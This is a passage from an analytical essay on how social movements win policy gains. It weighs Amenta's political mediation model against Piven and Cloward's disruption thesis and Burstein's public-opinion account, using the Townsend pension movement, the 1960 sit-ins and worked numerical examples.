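The rules do not fully remove the problem. Party control is easy to record, but a leader's private willingness to help often becomes known only years later, through letters and memoirs, when the outcome may influence how historians read them. The meaning of "favourable" also changes with the question. Amenta and Elliott expected control by either party to increase newspaper coverage of movements on both the left and the right, because a hostile government gives its opponents something to fight. But a hostile government is unfavourable for a movement that wants a new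 law. Both choices are reasonable, but a scholar who made them after seeing the results could make the model fit almost any pattern.

Because the model has five conditions, a defender can also find one missing after almost any defeat. It would count against the model if a law failed after researchers had recorded all five as present, or if a movement won a sweeping law while lacking several of them. Amenta and colleagues say only that a movement is "likely" to need all five, so refuting them would take several exceptions.

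### Beyond American institutions

Another objection is that Amenta and his colleagues built the model for the United States. The five conditions apply where a movement can rarely control the government through a party of its own, and where individual legislators matter a great deal. American candidates do not have to follow their party's platform, so movements judge each candidate by their votes and promises. Many movements have avoided close ties to one party so they could recruit supporters of both. The research is also mostly American. In the 2010 review, only 11 of the 54 examinations cover movements abroad or smaller American ones.

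In a parliamentary system with disciplined parties, legislators usually vote as their leaders decide. Campaigning against one member achieves little unless it threatens the party's majority or the leader's position. The pivotal officials are the prime minister, the responsible minister and sometimes the leader of a smaller coalition partner. A national lead-pipe campaign would therefore try to get its proposal into a party's manifesto before an election, or threaten to defeat that party in enough close seats to remove it from office.

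The partisan context also matters more than in the United States, because there are fewer places to block a bill and a governing party with a secure majority can usually pass what its leaders want. A movement with a friendly government may get a law more easily, though a new government can also repeal it more easily. A movement facing a hostile government may have no friendly committee chair to turn to.

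Electoral rules affect how easily a movement can form its own party. Under proportional representation, where parties win seats roughly in line with their share of the vote, a movement's party can enter parliament and even a governing coalition, as some green parties in Europe have done. Winner-take-all elections make this much harder. Amenta and Young found that no country with such elections had a significant "left-libertarian" party, a type that includes many green parties, in the 1970s and 1980s. In the United States, the women's, farmers' and labour organisations that Elisabeth Clemens studied all gave up on forming parties and turned to lobbying, which worked better. In countries where citizens can force a referendum, a movement can sometimes bypass officials.

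Amenta and his colleagues could reply that the general claim still holds. In any democracy, officials respond to movements that can help or hurt what they value, and need less persuading when they already agree. This is a fair reply, but a researcher testing the claim outside the United States has to establish which officials are pivotal in each country and what they fear losing. The test depends on getting these judgments right, and the researcher has to make them before looking at who won.

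## The Townsend Plan and old-age pensions, 1934–1950

The American pension movement is a good test of the mediation model because a single movement made one main demand of both friendly and unfriendly governments, in Washington and in 48 states. Its largest organisation, the Townsend Plan, grew out of a letter that Francis Townsend, a doctor in Long Beach, California, sent to a local newspaper in 1933.

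### Two hundred dollars a month

Townsend wanted the federal government to pay $200 a month to every citizen aged 60 or over. According to *The Townsend Plan's Pension Scheme* (DeWitt 2001), recipients would have to be retired, have no history of "habitual criminality" and spend the whole sum in the United States within 30 days. Nobody would have to contribute first, and millionaires would qualify. A 2% tax on every business and financial transaction would fund the pensions. The average wage in 1935 was about $100 a month, so a retired couple would have received about four times what a typical worker earned.

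Townsend also saw the plan as a cure for the Depression. If pensioners had to spend their money at once, sales would rise, and the tax on those sales would pay the next month's pensions. DeWitt points out that this could work only if the tax drew on money that people were hoarding. Otherwise it would simply move spending from workers to the retired. About 12 million Americans were over 60, so the pensions would have cost some $29 billion a year, compared with a national income of $46 billion in 1933.

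The idea still spread quickly. Amenta and Elliott, in *What Drives Progressive Policy?* (2019), estimate that the organisation had about 1.5 million members in 8,000 clubs by early 1936. DeWitt gives 2.2 million, and Historical Thinking Matters, a teaching website, gives more than five million. The highest figure is hard to believe because it would equal about 40% of Americans over 60. The lowest fits better with *An Age-Based Mobilisation* (2008), which estimates that the organisation mobilised a tenth of the country's elderly.

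The clubs met often to hear speakers, collect donations and plan political work. Members sent Congress petitions with millions of signatures, and some clubs recruited allies. The Congressional Record (1939) lists a petition for the movement's bill from the Townsend club of Marissa, Illinois, endorsed by local branches of two miners' unions. The organisation also endorsed candidates for Congress. John McGroarty, California's elderly poet laureate, won a seat and introduced the first Townsend bill in 1935. By the late 1930s more than 100 members of Congress belonged to a Townsend caucus, according to *The Townsend Plan* (2024), an interview with Amenta published by UCI, where he teaches.

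### From the 1935 Act to the 1950 amendments

President Roosevelt appointed a committee to design a social insurance programme in June 1934, when Townsend's organisation was only months old, and sent the resulting bill to Congress in January 1935. Townsend's supporters pressured the House committee considering the bill into hearing evidence on their plan as well, but the hearing went badly. The sponsors admitted that they had made up their estimate of the country's total transactions. Townsend then returned with an economist, Robert Doane, who told the committee that a 2% tax would raise at most $9.6 billion a year, a third of what the pensions would cost.

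Congress rejected the Townsend bill and passed Roosevelt's, which the House approved by 372 to 33, according to the congressional vote database Voteview (*74th Congress > House > Vote 39*). The Social Security Act created two programmes for the elderly. Old Age Assistance shared the cost of state pensions for poor old people and began paying almost at once. Old Age Insurance, now called Social Security, paid workers a pension in return for contributions. It offered $35 a month to someone who had earned $100 a month for 40 years. The Social Security Administration's *The Townsend Plan Movement* describes Townsend's followers as bitterly disappointed by the small payments, the delay and the requirement to have worked.

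According to Amenta and Elliott's figures, Townsend's organisation kept growing for months after Congress passed the Act, which contradicts DeWitt's claim that support for Townsend eroded rapidly after the hearings. The hearings probably damaged Townsend's credibility with officials but not with pensioners.

Over the next three years the movement used more assertive tactics. In 1936 a separate group, Colorado's National Annuity League, won a ballot initiative that guaranteed people over 60 at least $45 a month. Similar initiatives in other states failed in 1938, including California's "Ham and Eggs" plan for $30 every Thursday. Many Townsend-endorsed candidates won seats in Congress that year, but so did many conservatives, and a coalition of Republicans and southern Democrats took control.

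Old-age pensions returned to the agenda in 1939. The administration thought collecting payroll taxes without yet paying benefits had helped cause a recession, and Republicans wanted to stop a scheduled tax rise. Senator Joshua Lee of Oklahoma proposed a federal pension of $40 a month for every citizen over 60 who was not working. That was about the median amount the public favoured and twice the average payment at the time. The Senate rejected it 55 to 16 (Voteview). But Congress raised the federal contribution to Old Age Assistance to as much as $20 a month per person, and extended Old Age Insurance to widows, children and dependent parents.

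The war pushed a new round of pension bills off the agenda in 1941, and Congress became even more conservative in 1943. The movement turned to the states, but Republicans had regained most northern legislatures and the movement's initiatives failed. The next large gain came in 1950, when President Truman and a Democratic Congress enacted amendments that substantially improved Old Age Insurance. The Social Security Administration dates the end of the Townsend Plan's appeal to those amendments.

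The table scores each period on the model's five conditions for major national change.

| | 1935 | 1939 | 1941–43 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable government | Yes for pensions, no for $200 | No | No | Yes |
| Issue on the agenda | Yes | Yes | Briefly | Yes |
| Strong organisation | Growing fast | Yes | Past its peak | Weak |
| Credible claims | To the public, not to officials | Partly, at $40 | Unclear | Unclear |
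| Assertive action | Little | Yes, at the 1938 elections | Yes, in some states | Little |
| Gains | Two pension programmes | Larger federal contribution, wider insurance | None of note | Much higher insurance benefits |

These scores are judgements made with the results already known, so they illustrate the model and don't test it. The 1939 result fits the model well. A strong movement facing an unfriendly Congress lost its main demand but saw an existing programme grow, which should take fewer conditions under the model. The 1935 and 1950 results make it harder to credit the movement. The largest gains came when the government was friendly, although the movement lacked credible claims in 1935 and was weak in 1950. We would expect much the same pattern if only the party in power mattered. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare places where the movement differed in strength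 under similar governments.

### Comparing the states

Old Age Assistance provided that variation because each state set its own payments. Amenta, Carruthers and Zylan compared the states in their 1992 article, using QCA. The 1999 study of California, *The Strategies and Contexts of Social Protest*, combined a historical account with regressions and a "similar systems" comparison of cases that share most of their background but differ in the feature of interest. In it, Amenta, Halfmann and Young concluded that the movement's effect on California's pensions varied with the political context, as the model predicts. But the Townsend Plan began in California, so the case shows what the movement could do where it was unusually strong.

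*Age for Leisure?* (Amenta, Caren and Olasky, 2005) covered all the states. It examined the level of Old Age Assistance in each state in the 1930s and 1940s and how senators voted in 1939 on a generous pension, almost certainly the Lee proposal. The regressions pooled figures for many states and years and controlled for other influences, including public opinion.

The movement influenced both outcomes even after these controls. Public opinion also had an effect, since states whose residents favoured larger pensions tended to pay more. Lee's proposal needed 20 more of the 71 Senate votes cast to pass, so the movement could have won over several senators and still fallen far short.

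The researchers also ran a qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which they called "fuzzy set" but Amenta and Elliott later described as "crisp-set". In a crisp set a state either has a feature or doesn't, while in a fuzzy set it can have the feature to a degree. The later description is probably right, because Amenta worked on both papers and the later one explains the earlier method in more detail. The confusion may come from the name of the software, which handles both kinds.

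### How QCA finds a route to an outcome

A regression usually estimates how much each condition adds to an outcome, holding the others constant. QCA instead identifies combinations of conditions linked to the outcome, and it can find more than one, which suits a model with several routes to influence.

In the 2019 paper, Amenta and Elliott applied fuzzy-set QCA to the 48 states. They first measured how generous each state's pensions were in 1936–38, after allowing for its average income and its share of old people. Then they scored each state between 0 and 1 on six conditions:

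- *Democratic obstacles*: the state denied many citizens the vote, as all eleven states of the former Confederacy did, or had parties that ran on jobs and favours for supporters.
- *Administrative strength*: the state's labour commissioners had long had the authority to make rules.
- *Democratic government*: Democrats held the governorship and both houses of the legislature for a substantial part of the period.
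- *Public support*: residents favoured larger pensions in a 1938 Gallup poll than the state's income would predict.
- *Mobilisation*: the state had many Townsend clubs per congressional district. A state with 73 or more scored 1, one with 30 scored 0.5, and one with 3 or fewer scored 0.
- *Assertive action*: a large share of the state's members of Congress had won in 1936 with Townsend's endorsement.

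Six conditions, each present or absent, make 64 possible combinations. The researcher lists the combinations that occur and marks those whose states consistently had generous pensions. There were twelve of these, containing 14 states. If two marked combinations differ only in public support, then public support was not needed there, and the researcher drops it. Repeating this leaves a few shorter combinations, called solution terms in QCA. Amenta and Elliott found four, all of which required the absence of democratic obstacles.

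| Route to generous pensions, 1936–38 | States | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong administration, no assertive action | Arizona, Colorado, Massachusetts, Nevada, New Hampshire | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Strong administration, Democratic government, weak public support | Arizona, Idaho, Utah, Washington | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| Many clubs, assertive action, no Democratic government | California, Maine, North Dakota, Oregon, South Dakota | 0.86 | 0.34 |
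| Assertive action, public support, no Democratic government | Maine, Minnesota, Oregon | 0.85 | 0.17 |

In the third route, pensions were generous if citizens could vote freely, Democrats did not control the state government, and the state had many Townsend clubs and had sent several Townsend-endorsed candidates to Congress. California is one example. A state's membership in the route equals its lowest score on the four conditions, so a state that scores 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 has a membership of 0.6.

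Consistency measures how reliably states on a route had the outcome, and coverage measures how much of the outcome the route accounts for. Suppose three states have memberships of 0.6, 0.8 and 0 in a route, and score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 for generosity. The overlap is the sum of the smaller number for each state, which is 0.6 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.1. Consistency is the overlap divided by total membership in the route, 1.1 ÷ 1.4, or 0.79. Coverage is the overlap divided by total generosity, 1.1 ÷ 2.3, or 0.48. The real third route was more consistent than this invented one but covered only a third of the outcome. Wisconsin also met the third route's conditions but seems not to have had generous pensions, which is one reason the route's consistency is below 1.

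### What the routes say about the model

Amenta and Elliott conclude that about half the generous states became so through ordinary politics and half through the movement. Their table lists eight states in the first group and six in the second. But Colorado, in the first group, owed its pension to the National Annuity League's initiative, so it belongs with the movement states, which makes the split seven each.

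The results support the model's prediction that assertive action can make up for an unfriendly government, as the third route shows. They give less support to its prediction that many clubs, combined with either a friendly government or a capable agency, should be enough without assertive action. Neither combination appears among the routes for 1936–38. In Utah and Washington, a Democratic government and a strong administration went with generous pensions, and the analysis dropped the number of clubs as unnecessary. Generous pensions seem to have come either from friendly, capable officials or, where officials were unfriendly, from assertive action by the movement.

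Eleven of the 17 states with generous pensions in 1936–38 still had them in 1947–49, but the routes to generosity had changed, and all of them now included a strong pension movement. In Arizona, Utah and Washington, the movement was combined with an early generous pension, a strong administration and Democratic government. Friendly officials could apparently create a good pension without much pressure, but inflation reduced the value of payments, and a movement had to keep asking for increases. These later results cover only about half of the outcome. Oklahoma was the only state whose route combined a movement, assertive action, public support and a Democratic government without an early generous pension, and that route's consistency was only 0.67.

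Public support was not enough by itself in either period. Amenta and Elliott say their results also support a stricter version of the model, associated with Giugni, in which a movement wins only when it has both a friendly government and public support. That reading is generous, because assertive action combined with public support led to policy gains in states without Democratic governments, while the stricter version requires a friendly government.

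The result is clearest for the ten states with the least generous pensions, all of which had obstacles to democracy and none of which had any assertive action by the movement. Florida had many Townsend clubs, and its old people could join one as easily as Californians could, but it still paid low pensions. It was one of the eleven states that kept black citizens and many poor white citizens from voting, so its politicians had much less to fear from the clubs.

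### Weak points in the evidence

The method allows 64 combinations, but there were only 48 states. The twelve combinations that went with generous pensions contained just 14 states, so most rested on a single state. As in the 2005 study, Amenta and Elliott counted a combination as real if even one state had it. Their findings changed little when they tried different cut-off points for their scores, but this check can't show whether Idaho or Minnesota would have behaved the same way with a different governor.

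The measure of assertive action has a more serious problem. It counts endorsed candidates who won, and an organisation that wants to look powerful has good reason to endorse likely winners. A popular congressman who had always favoured pensions would raise his state's score even if the endorsement brought him no votes. The same doubt applies to 1938, when a national swing helped any endorsed Republican who won. A better test would compare endorsed candidates in close races with others of their party in similar districts.

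The endorsements are also an indirect measure, because state legislatures set pensions while the endorsements were for seats in Congress. The winners did not take office until 1937, after the first year of the period. Amenta and Elliott reply that states had held almost no pension initiatives by then, so there was little other assertive action to count. An organisation that could help elect members of Congress could plausibly frighten state legislators who faced the same voters. This is reasonable, but it means the measure reflects the movement's general political strength in a state rather than a particular threat to the people who set pensions.

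The findings also depend on how governments are scored. Amenta and Elliott describe the states on the last two routes as Republican, or at least not under Democratic control. But Minnesota had governors from the Farmer-Labor Party, which was to the left of most Democrats. If Minnesota's government was friendlier to pensions than its score indicates, the state is weaker evidence that assertive action can overcome an unfriendly government.

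Average payments do not show how many of a state's old people received anything. Broadstreet's *The Electoral Effects of Old-Age Assistance and the Social Security Act*, a summary of research on the programme, explains that states often had to choose between paying more to each recipient and covering more people. Judged by average payments, a state that paid a few people well would count as generous even if most of its elderly got nothing. Total benefits to the group would be a better measure by Amenta's own collective-benefit standard. The same research found that larger payments increased turnout in counties with many old people, but wider coverage did not. An average rise of $84 a year per recipient added about 0.9 percentage points to turnout. Pension gains may therefore have strengthened old people's ability to defend them.

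Amenta took part in all of these studies. Old people are also an unusually sympathetic group, as Amenta and Elliott acknowledge, so a movement for prisoners or immigrants might do worse in the same states. But studying one movement across 48 governments keeps its demands and leaders constant, which a comparison of pensions with civil rights could not do.

### Experts, businessmen and Roosevelt

Other scholars give the pension movement little credit for Social Security. Domhoff, in *How Corporate Moderates Created the Social Security Act*, argues that business leaders from firms such as Standard Oil of New Jersey and General Electric supported the Act, and that experts paid by John D. Rockefeller Jr. worked on its key parts. In his account, the principles came from company pension plans, which employers had used since the 1870s to retire older workers and, they hoped, to reduce strikes. Domhoff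 and Webber, in *Class and Power in the New Deal*, reject the view that protest and disruption explain the legislation, and contend that the opposition had no viable alternative.

Business continued to influence the bill after it was drafted. In June 1935, according to Voteview, senators voted 51 to 35 to exempt firms whose own pension schemes were at least as good as the government's, but the final Act left the exemption out.

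Much of Domhoff's argument is compatible with the mediation model because they mostly explain different things. Domhoff concentrates on old-age and unemployment insurance and treats Old Age Assistance as less important for theories of power. The pension movement's measured effects are mainly on Old Age Assistance, which paid out more than Old Age Insurance until the 1950s. Who designed the federal law also doesn't explain why states paid such different pensions under it. Business experts may have designed the insurance programme while the Townsend clubs affected how much an old person in California received.

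Accounts conflict over why the Act passed when it did. In a memoir published after Roosevelt's death, his labour secretary, Frances Perkins, recalled him saying that Congress "can't stand the pressure of the Townsend Plan" unless the administration was working on a solid alternative. DeWitt treats this as some evidence that Roosevelt introduced his proposals when he did to head off Townsend, though it rests on one person's memory of a conversation. The movement is unlikely to have prompted the proposals in the first place, since Roosevelt had appointed his committee before the Townsend Plan became a national force. It could still have sped up the bill or made it harder for members of Congress to vote against any pension at all. Without Townsend there would probably have been an old-age programme in the 1930s, though perhaps a later or less generous one.

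The movement did less to change how Americans thought about pensions than to raise them. *Social Movements and “Social Security”* (2022), another study from Amenta's research programme, examines six episodes in the 1930s and 1940s in which the pension movement had broad influence over legislation. It covers the ideas built into each law, such as who deserves a pension and why, and how national newspapers explained the law when it passed. The movement influenced these ideas or their coverage in only some of the episodes, and sometimes its actions backfired. The study argues that a mass organisation finds it harder to change the ideas in a policy than to get an issue onto the agenda, win votes or raise payments, because changing ideas requires different skills and a different political context. Townsend had asked for a pension that every retired citizen would receive by right, but Old Age Insurance,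 the programme that lasted, rests on the idea that workers earn their pensions through contributions.

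## The view that disruption wins without allies

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward thought that poor people seldom win much by holding meetings, gathering petitions and endorsing candidates, as the Townsend clubs did. In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), they studied four American movements: the unemployed and the industrial workers of the 1930s, the southern civil rights movement, and the welfare recipients who organised in the 1960s. They concluded that these movements made their gains through mass defiance, and that political leaders made concessions to protect themselves, whether or not they supported the cause.

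### Withdrawing cooperation

Piven and Cloward define disruption as withdrawing a contribution that other people depend on. Striking workers can shut a factory, and tenants who withhold rent can bankrupt a landlord. In a later interview with Global Dialogue, a sociology magazine, Piven described domestic workers' refusal to work as "sand in the gears" and in effect a strike. Disruption need not be violent. Piven and Cloward thought that poor people usually avoid violence because the authorities punish it so harshly.

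How much leverage a group gains depends on how badly others need what it withholds, whether the people it disrupts have anything to concede, and whether it can protect itself from reprisals. Poor people are usually weak on all three counts. Slum landlords and sweatshop owners often have little to give up, and the unemployed have no labour to withhold, so they can only refuse to keep the peace. Piven and Cloward therefore argue only that disruption, though weak and risky, is the one form of power poor people have.

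Piven and Cloward accuse organisers of wasting periods of unrest. Organisers in the 1930s and 1960s mostly believed that a permanent organisation with a large membership would give poor people lasting influence. When tenants fought off the marshals who came to evict them, organisers set up building committees. An organisation also needs money and recognition, and its leaders sought both from officials and other powerful people, who helped because organisations drew angry crowds off the streets and into meeting rooms. Once the unrest ended, these backers no longer needed the organisations, and most of the organisations collapsed. Industrial unions survived because their members worked in mass production, which gave them unusual advantages.

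One reviewer accused Piven and Cloward of adoring spontaneity. They replied that they objected to mass-membership bureaucracies, not to coordinated action. They noted that leaders of the southern civil rights movement had concentrated on coordinating mass protest.

### Frightened officials and sympathetic ones

Piven and Cloward thought that the success of disruption depends on electoral conditions. In ordinary times, leaders can ignore disruption that affects nobody important, such as a crowd in a welfare office, and use force against disruption that affects important people, as they did against railway strikers in the late nineteenth century. Both responses become riskier when economic and social change has loosened voters' loyalties, because leaders can no longer predict whom they will offend. Conceding something then becomes safer. Piven and Cloward saw this instability in 1932, when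 urban workers abandoned the Republicans, and again in 1956 and 1960, when some black voters left the Democrats or stayed at home.

They write that the electoral system "mediates" the political impact of disruption. Amenta and colleagues therefore classify this theory as a political mediation model, one in which officials react quickly to disorder. Amenta's own version gives more weight to slower pressure through elections. In both versions, a movement gains by changing what officials stand to lose, and the same protest can succeed in one year and fail in another.

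The two theories differ over whether a movement needs sympathetic officials or only frightened ones. Amenta argues that a movement seeking a new benefit typically needs like-minded officials to create it. Piven and Cloward think frightened leaders will act even against their own allies. Democratic leaders, for example, gave way on segregation in public places even though this set them against the southern plantation owners who had long supported them.

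Piven and Cloward's four cases cannot settle the disagreement. In the 1930s, the voters who made political coalitions unstable also put Democrats in office, so the government became frightened and sympathetic at the same time. Piven and Cloward also acknowledge that groups the government relied on strongly sympathized with strikers and civil rights demonstrators, which made repression risky. Even by their account, disruption seems to need sympathetic bystanders.

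### Gamson's unruly groups

William Gamson's study of 53 American challenging groups offers broader evidence, because he did not choose groups for their disruptiveness. He found that groups using violence, strikes or other coercion won new advantages more often than most. Groups that suffered attacks without fighting back did badly.

In a passage that Piven and Cloward quote, Gamson argues that violence grows from "an impatience born of confidence" and occurs when public hostility to the victim makes it fairly safe. A group that turns to violence may therefore already be winning, and Gamson did not conclude that violence causes success. Only a handful of his groups used violence, so one or two different outcomes would have changed the pattern.

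His results on organisation contradict Piven and Cloward. Groups with a bureaucratic structure were more likely to win new advantages than looser ones.

Later researchers reached different conclusions from the same data. In 1979 Homer Steedly and John Foley still found that groups willing to use sanctions were more likely to succeed, but so were groups with allies and groups with limited goals. In 1980 the sociologist Jack Goldstone argued that neither organisation nor tactics made much difference. He found that groups that wanted to replace the people in power nearly always failed, that most others eventually won something, and that the timing of their gains followed national crises. His argument supports Piven and Cloward's view that instability matters but undermines their claim that disruption produces the gains. The data cover only 53 groups over 145 years, too few to establish which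 of these explanations is right.

### Sit-ins in 334 cities

The sit-ins of 1960 allow a much better test. Black students sat at lunch counters in southern shops that sold to black customers but refused to let them sit down to eat. Biggs and Andrews (2015), in *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, examined 334 cities in the South and its border states, 66 of which had a sit-in between 1 February and 14 April 1960. They used lists kept by the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), a civil rights organisation, to find which cities had desegregated lunch counters. No southern city had done so by mid-April, so all the sit-ins they measured came before desegregation. By the end of 1961, 90 of the 334 cities had at least one desegregated counter.

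Students may have protested mainly in cities that were ready to change anyway. Biggs and Andrews therefore controlled for the strength of local movement organisations, white voters' support for segregation, black residents' incomes and other conditions. A sit-in still made the odds of desegregation by the end of 1960 about five times as high, which would raise a city's chance from 10% to about 36%.

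The result held up well. Comparing cities only with others in the same state still gave odds 4.3 times as high. A second list, from the Southern Regional Council, which promoted interracial cooperation, gave an even larger effect. In one of many alternative analyses, the estimate fell to 2.8 and narrowly missed statistical significance. The comparison can't rule out unmeasured differences between cities, such as having a few pragmatic shop owners. Students usually combined sit-ins with pickets and boycotts, so the estimate covers whole campaigns rather than sit-ins alone.

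Biggs and Andrews treated the presence of a local affiliate of the Southern Regional Council as a sign of allies among white leaders, and found that it did not significantly affect desegregation. This is the best evidence for the view that disruption can win without allies, though the measure is crude and dates from 1955.

Organised hostility mattered much more. In the 1960 results, a white supremacist organisation in the county cut the odds of desegregation by five-sixths. By the end of 1961, no city in four Deep South states had desegregated a lunch counter. So protesters could often win without powerful allies, but they rarely won where their opponents were strong. Biggs and Andrews estimated the effects of sit-ins and political conditions separately, which doesn't show whether a sit-in achieved more in a less hostile city.

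Biggs and Andrews's results also count against the claim that formal organisation wastes the opportunity for change. Cities with more members of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the largest civil rights organisation, were no more likely to have sit-ins, but they were more likely to desegregate afterwards. Raising membership from 22, the median, to 354 almost quadrupled the odds of desegregation by the end of 1960. Students and CORE chapters spread the protests, while established leaders usually negotiated the settlements. But NAACP membership had no significant effect when Biggs and Andrews used the Southern Regional Council's list.

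Piven and Cloward were closer to the truth about whether protest builds organizations. *The Wave of Sit-In Protests in the American South, 1960*, Biggs's summary of his research, reports that civil rights organizations did not gain more members or local affiliates in cities with sit-ins than in other cities. The main exception was the new Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee.

### What giving in costs a shop

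Local civil rights campaigns in the South won concessions even though white opinion was hostile and segregationists organised against them. In *The Calculus of Compromise*, Luders (2012) explains this by comparing two costs to the target of a protest. Disruption costs are what the target loses while the protest continues, and concession costs are what it would lose by giving in.

| | Low concession costs | High concession costs |
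|---|---|---|
| High disruption costs | Gives in | Wavers |
| Low disruption costs | Follows what others do | Resists |

Suppose a department store loses $5,000 a week during a sit-in and boycott, because black customers stay away and white customers avoid the trouble. If the store desegregated its lunch counter, it would lose $3,000 a week from white customers who objected. The owner has a reason to give in even if he is a segregationist. If segregationists then organise a boycott of any store that desegregates, the concession might cost $8,000 a week, and he will hold out. If every store in town desegregates on the same day, white customers have no segregated store to switch to, and the concession might cost him $500 a week.

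In the case studies of Luders's *Local Struggles* (2012), targets weigh both their own exposure to the protest and what they expect third parties to do. This helps explain why shop owners negotiated as a group. Six Nashville stores desegregated together in May 1960, without telling the press beforehand. In Austin, managers of the national chains Woolworths and Kress refused to act unless locally owned stores joined them, because they feared looking like "Yankee Merchants". It also explains why white supremacist organisations were such an obstacle, since they could make conceding more damaging.

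Sidney Smyer, a rich property developer, led the Birmingham business elite's push for integration during the boycott of 1963, according to ArcaMax's *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*. He was frightened rather than sympathetic, and said that May, "I'm still a segregationist."

Hostile officials often could not prevent these concessions. Segregation at lunch counters rested mainly on custom, so shops could end it without legislators passing a new law. But in Albany, Georgia, the city commission stopped businesses that were trying to concede. Officials could also close facilities that their cities owned, and according to Time magazine, a few cities closed their parks and swimming pools rather than integrate them.

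### From shops to governments

Biggs and Andrews limit their conclusions to targets like the ones they studied, which were businesses on busy shopping streets that depended partly on black customers. The campaigns were also part of a wave that spread quickly across the region, so shop owners could expect protests to reach their own city. An isolated protest against a target that does not depend on the protesters is likely to achieve less.

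Other protests against businesses have had effects well beyond the place where they happened. Biggs and Andrews cite research showing that Wal-Mart was less likely to open a planned store if protesters had already blocked one in a nearby city. They also cite a study finding that violence at American abortion clinics reduced abortions in the surrounding area. But the reduction was brief, and abortions rose in neighbouring areas.

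A sit-in can pressure a shop owner by reducing sales, but passing a law takes a majority of legislators, who don't lose those sales. In 1960 and 1961, about half of civil rights protests in the South targeted businesses. Andrews and Gaby (2015), in *Local Protest and Federal Policy*, argue that the movement's influence on President Kennedy's decision to seek major civil rights legislation was therefore indirect. Even the Montgomery bus boycott, which hurt the bus company for a year because black people made up about 75% of riders, ended only after the Supreme Court had ruled against segregation on buses.

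Gains that depend on fear of disruption can also be lost when that fear fades. Piven and Cloward say that insurgency is always short-lived, and that the Workers' Alliance, the main organisation of the unemployed in the 1930s, could not keep relief payments flowing. They blame such failures on the loss of militancy. In the mediation model, a lasting programme needs officials who will defend it after protests end. Both explanations could be true of the 1930s, since protest declined while conservatives gained strength in Congress.

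Disruption can also provoke laws that leave a movement worse off. In 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted unions, in response to a strike wave that *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a critique of *Poor People's Movements* in the magazine Dissent, calls the largest in the country's history. Critics of Piven and Cloward also blamed the disorder of the 1960s for helping Richard Nixon win over white voters. Piven and Cloward replied that any group that challenges important interests will provoke them, so a movement should be judged by whether it gained or lost on balance. They thought the political rights and much greater safety from terror that Black southerners won were plainly worth the backlash.

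They also told critics who wanted larger gains to show that larger gains had been possible. That demand is fair, but it applies equally to their own complaint that organisers wasted the opportunity by building organisations. To support that complaint, they would need evidence that more disruption would have won more, and their four cases include no similar movement whose organisers tried it.

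## The view that public opinion and elections do the work

Piven and Cloward, like Amenta, assume that elected officials respond to movements. Some political scientists find this puzzling because movements seem to add nothing to the influence of public opinion. If most voters disagree with a movement, a legislator who sides with it risks losing the next election. If most voters already agree with it, the legislator has a reason to act without any protest.

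Paul Burstein, an American sociologist, set out the sceptical case in a chapter for Giugni and colleagues. He argues that on issues voters notice, a movement can influence policy only through the voters.

### Re-election and attention

In Burstein's account, legislators want influence over their colleagues and good public policy, but they put re-election first and seldom risk defeat for anything else. They learn from an election whether voters are satisfied, but not why, so they turn to parties, lobby groups and movements for information about what voters want.

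Voters also ignore most issues most of the time, and a legislature can deal with only a few at once. Legislators follow the majority while voters are watching an issue, but once voters lose interest, the committees, agencies and organised groups that still care have more freedom. Policy can then drift away from what the public would choose.

Burstein derives his "direct impact" hypothesis from this. The larger and more lasting the majority behind a policy, and the more that majority cares about the issue, the less an organisation can change the legislature's decision by itself. In the studies he cites, public opinion had far more influence than organisations on what Congress did about equal employment, the Vietnam War and women's issues. He admits the evidence is only suggestive, because a proper test needs data on public opinion, on what legislators believed it to be, and on what the organisations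 did, and few researchers had collected all three.

Burstein also sees no useful distinction between movements and lobby groups and calls them all "interest organisations". His conclusions therefore cover business lobbies as well as movements, which makes them harder to compare with Amenta's.

### What a movement can still do

A movement that can't overrule the majority can still tell legislators something new about it, change what it wants or make it care more.

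The information a protest gives politicians has to be unexpected. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann contrasted protests against the 1991 Gulf War in two places. Politicians ignored the ones around San Francisco, where people demonstrate against every American military action. In Kansas City, the protests were unusual enough that supporters of the war felt obliged to hold their own demonstrations. Lohmann explains the East German protests of 1989 in a similar way. An estimated 6,500 people demonstrated on 25 September, 60,000 two weeks later and 325,000 on 6 November, and this rapid growth astonished the government. By this reasoning, even a large rally achieves little if it involves the usual people in the usual place.

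Burstein found little evidence that organisations change what the majority wants. Of the studies he knew that measured organisations, opinion and policy together, only Anne Costain's study of the American women's movement found an effect on opinion, and it found no direct effect on Congress.

Burstein is more confident about salience, meaning how much an issue matters to voters. He estimates that civil rights protests did little to change Americans' views on civil rights but made the issue far more important to them. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 just after that concern peaked, and by then most Americans opposed racial discrimination. Burstein thinks that similar protests in the 1920s could easily have led to repression instead. Drawing attention to an issue helps a movement only if policy lags behind public opinion, and it can hurt a movement that most voters oppose.

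### A rival explanation or a channel

If Burstein is right, many studies may have given movements too much credit. Campaigns tend to be strong where many people already share their aims. A researcher who compares places with and without a campaign but ignores public opinion may credit the campaign with a law that voters wanted anyway. These invented figures show how many of 40 states passed the lead-pipe bill.

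| | States with a campaign | States without one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong public support | 9 of 15 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Weak public support | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| All states | 10 of 20 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

Among states with the same level of support, a campaign made no difference to the chance of passage, even though the bottom row shows that chance to be 20 percentage points higher in states with a campaign. If support came first, opinion is a confounder, because it produced both the campaigns and the laws.

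The same figures could also arise if support was equally weak everywhere at the start and the campaigns raised it. Fifteen of the 20 campaign states ended with strong support, compared with five of the other 20, so a campaign raised the chance of strong support by 50 points. Strong support in turn raised the chance of passage by 40 points. Campaigns therefore raised the chance of passage by half of 40, or 20 points, which is the whole gap in the bottom row. In that case the campaigns caused the gap, and a researcher who controlled for opinion would have removed the effect they were looking for.

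To tell whether a campaign created public support or drew on support that already existed, researchers need polls from before it began, and these are often missing. The 1938 Gallup poll that Amenta and Elliott used to measure support for pensions came four years after Townsend's followers began organising, so researchers can't use it to tell how much of that support the clubs had created. The 2005 pension study found that the movement had an effect after controlling for opinion. If the clubs had raised support for pensions, that estimate was too low.

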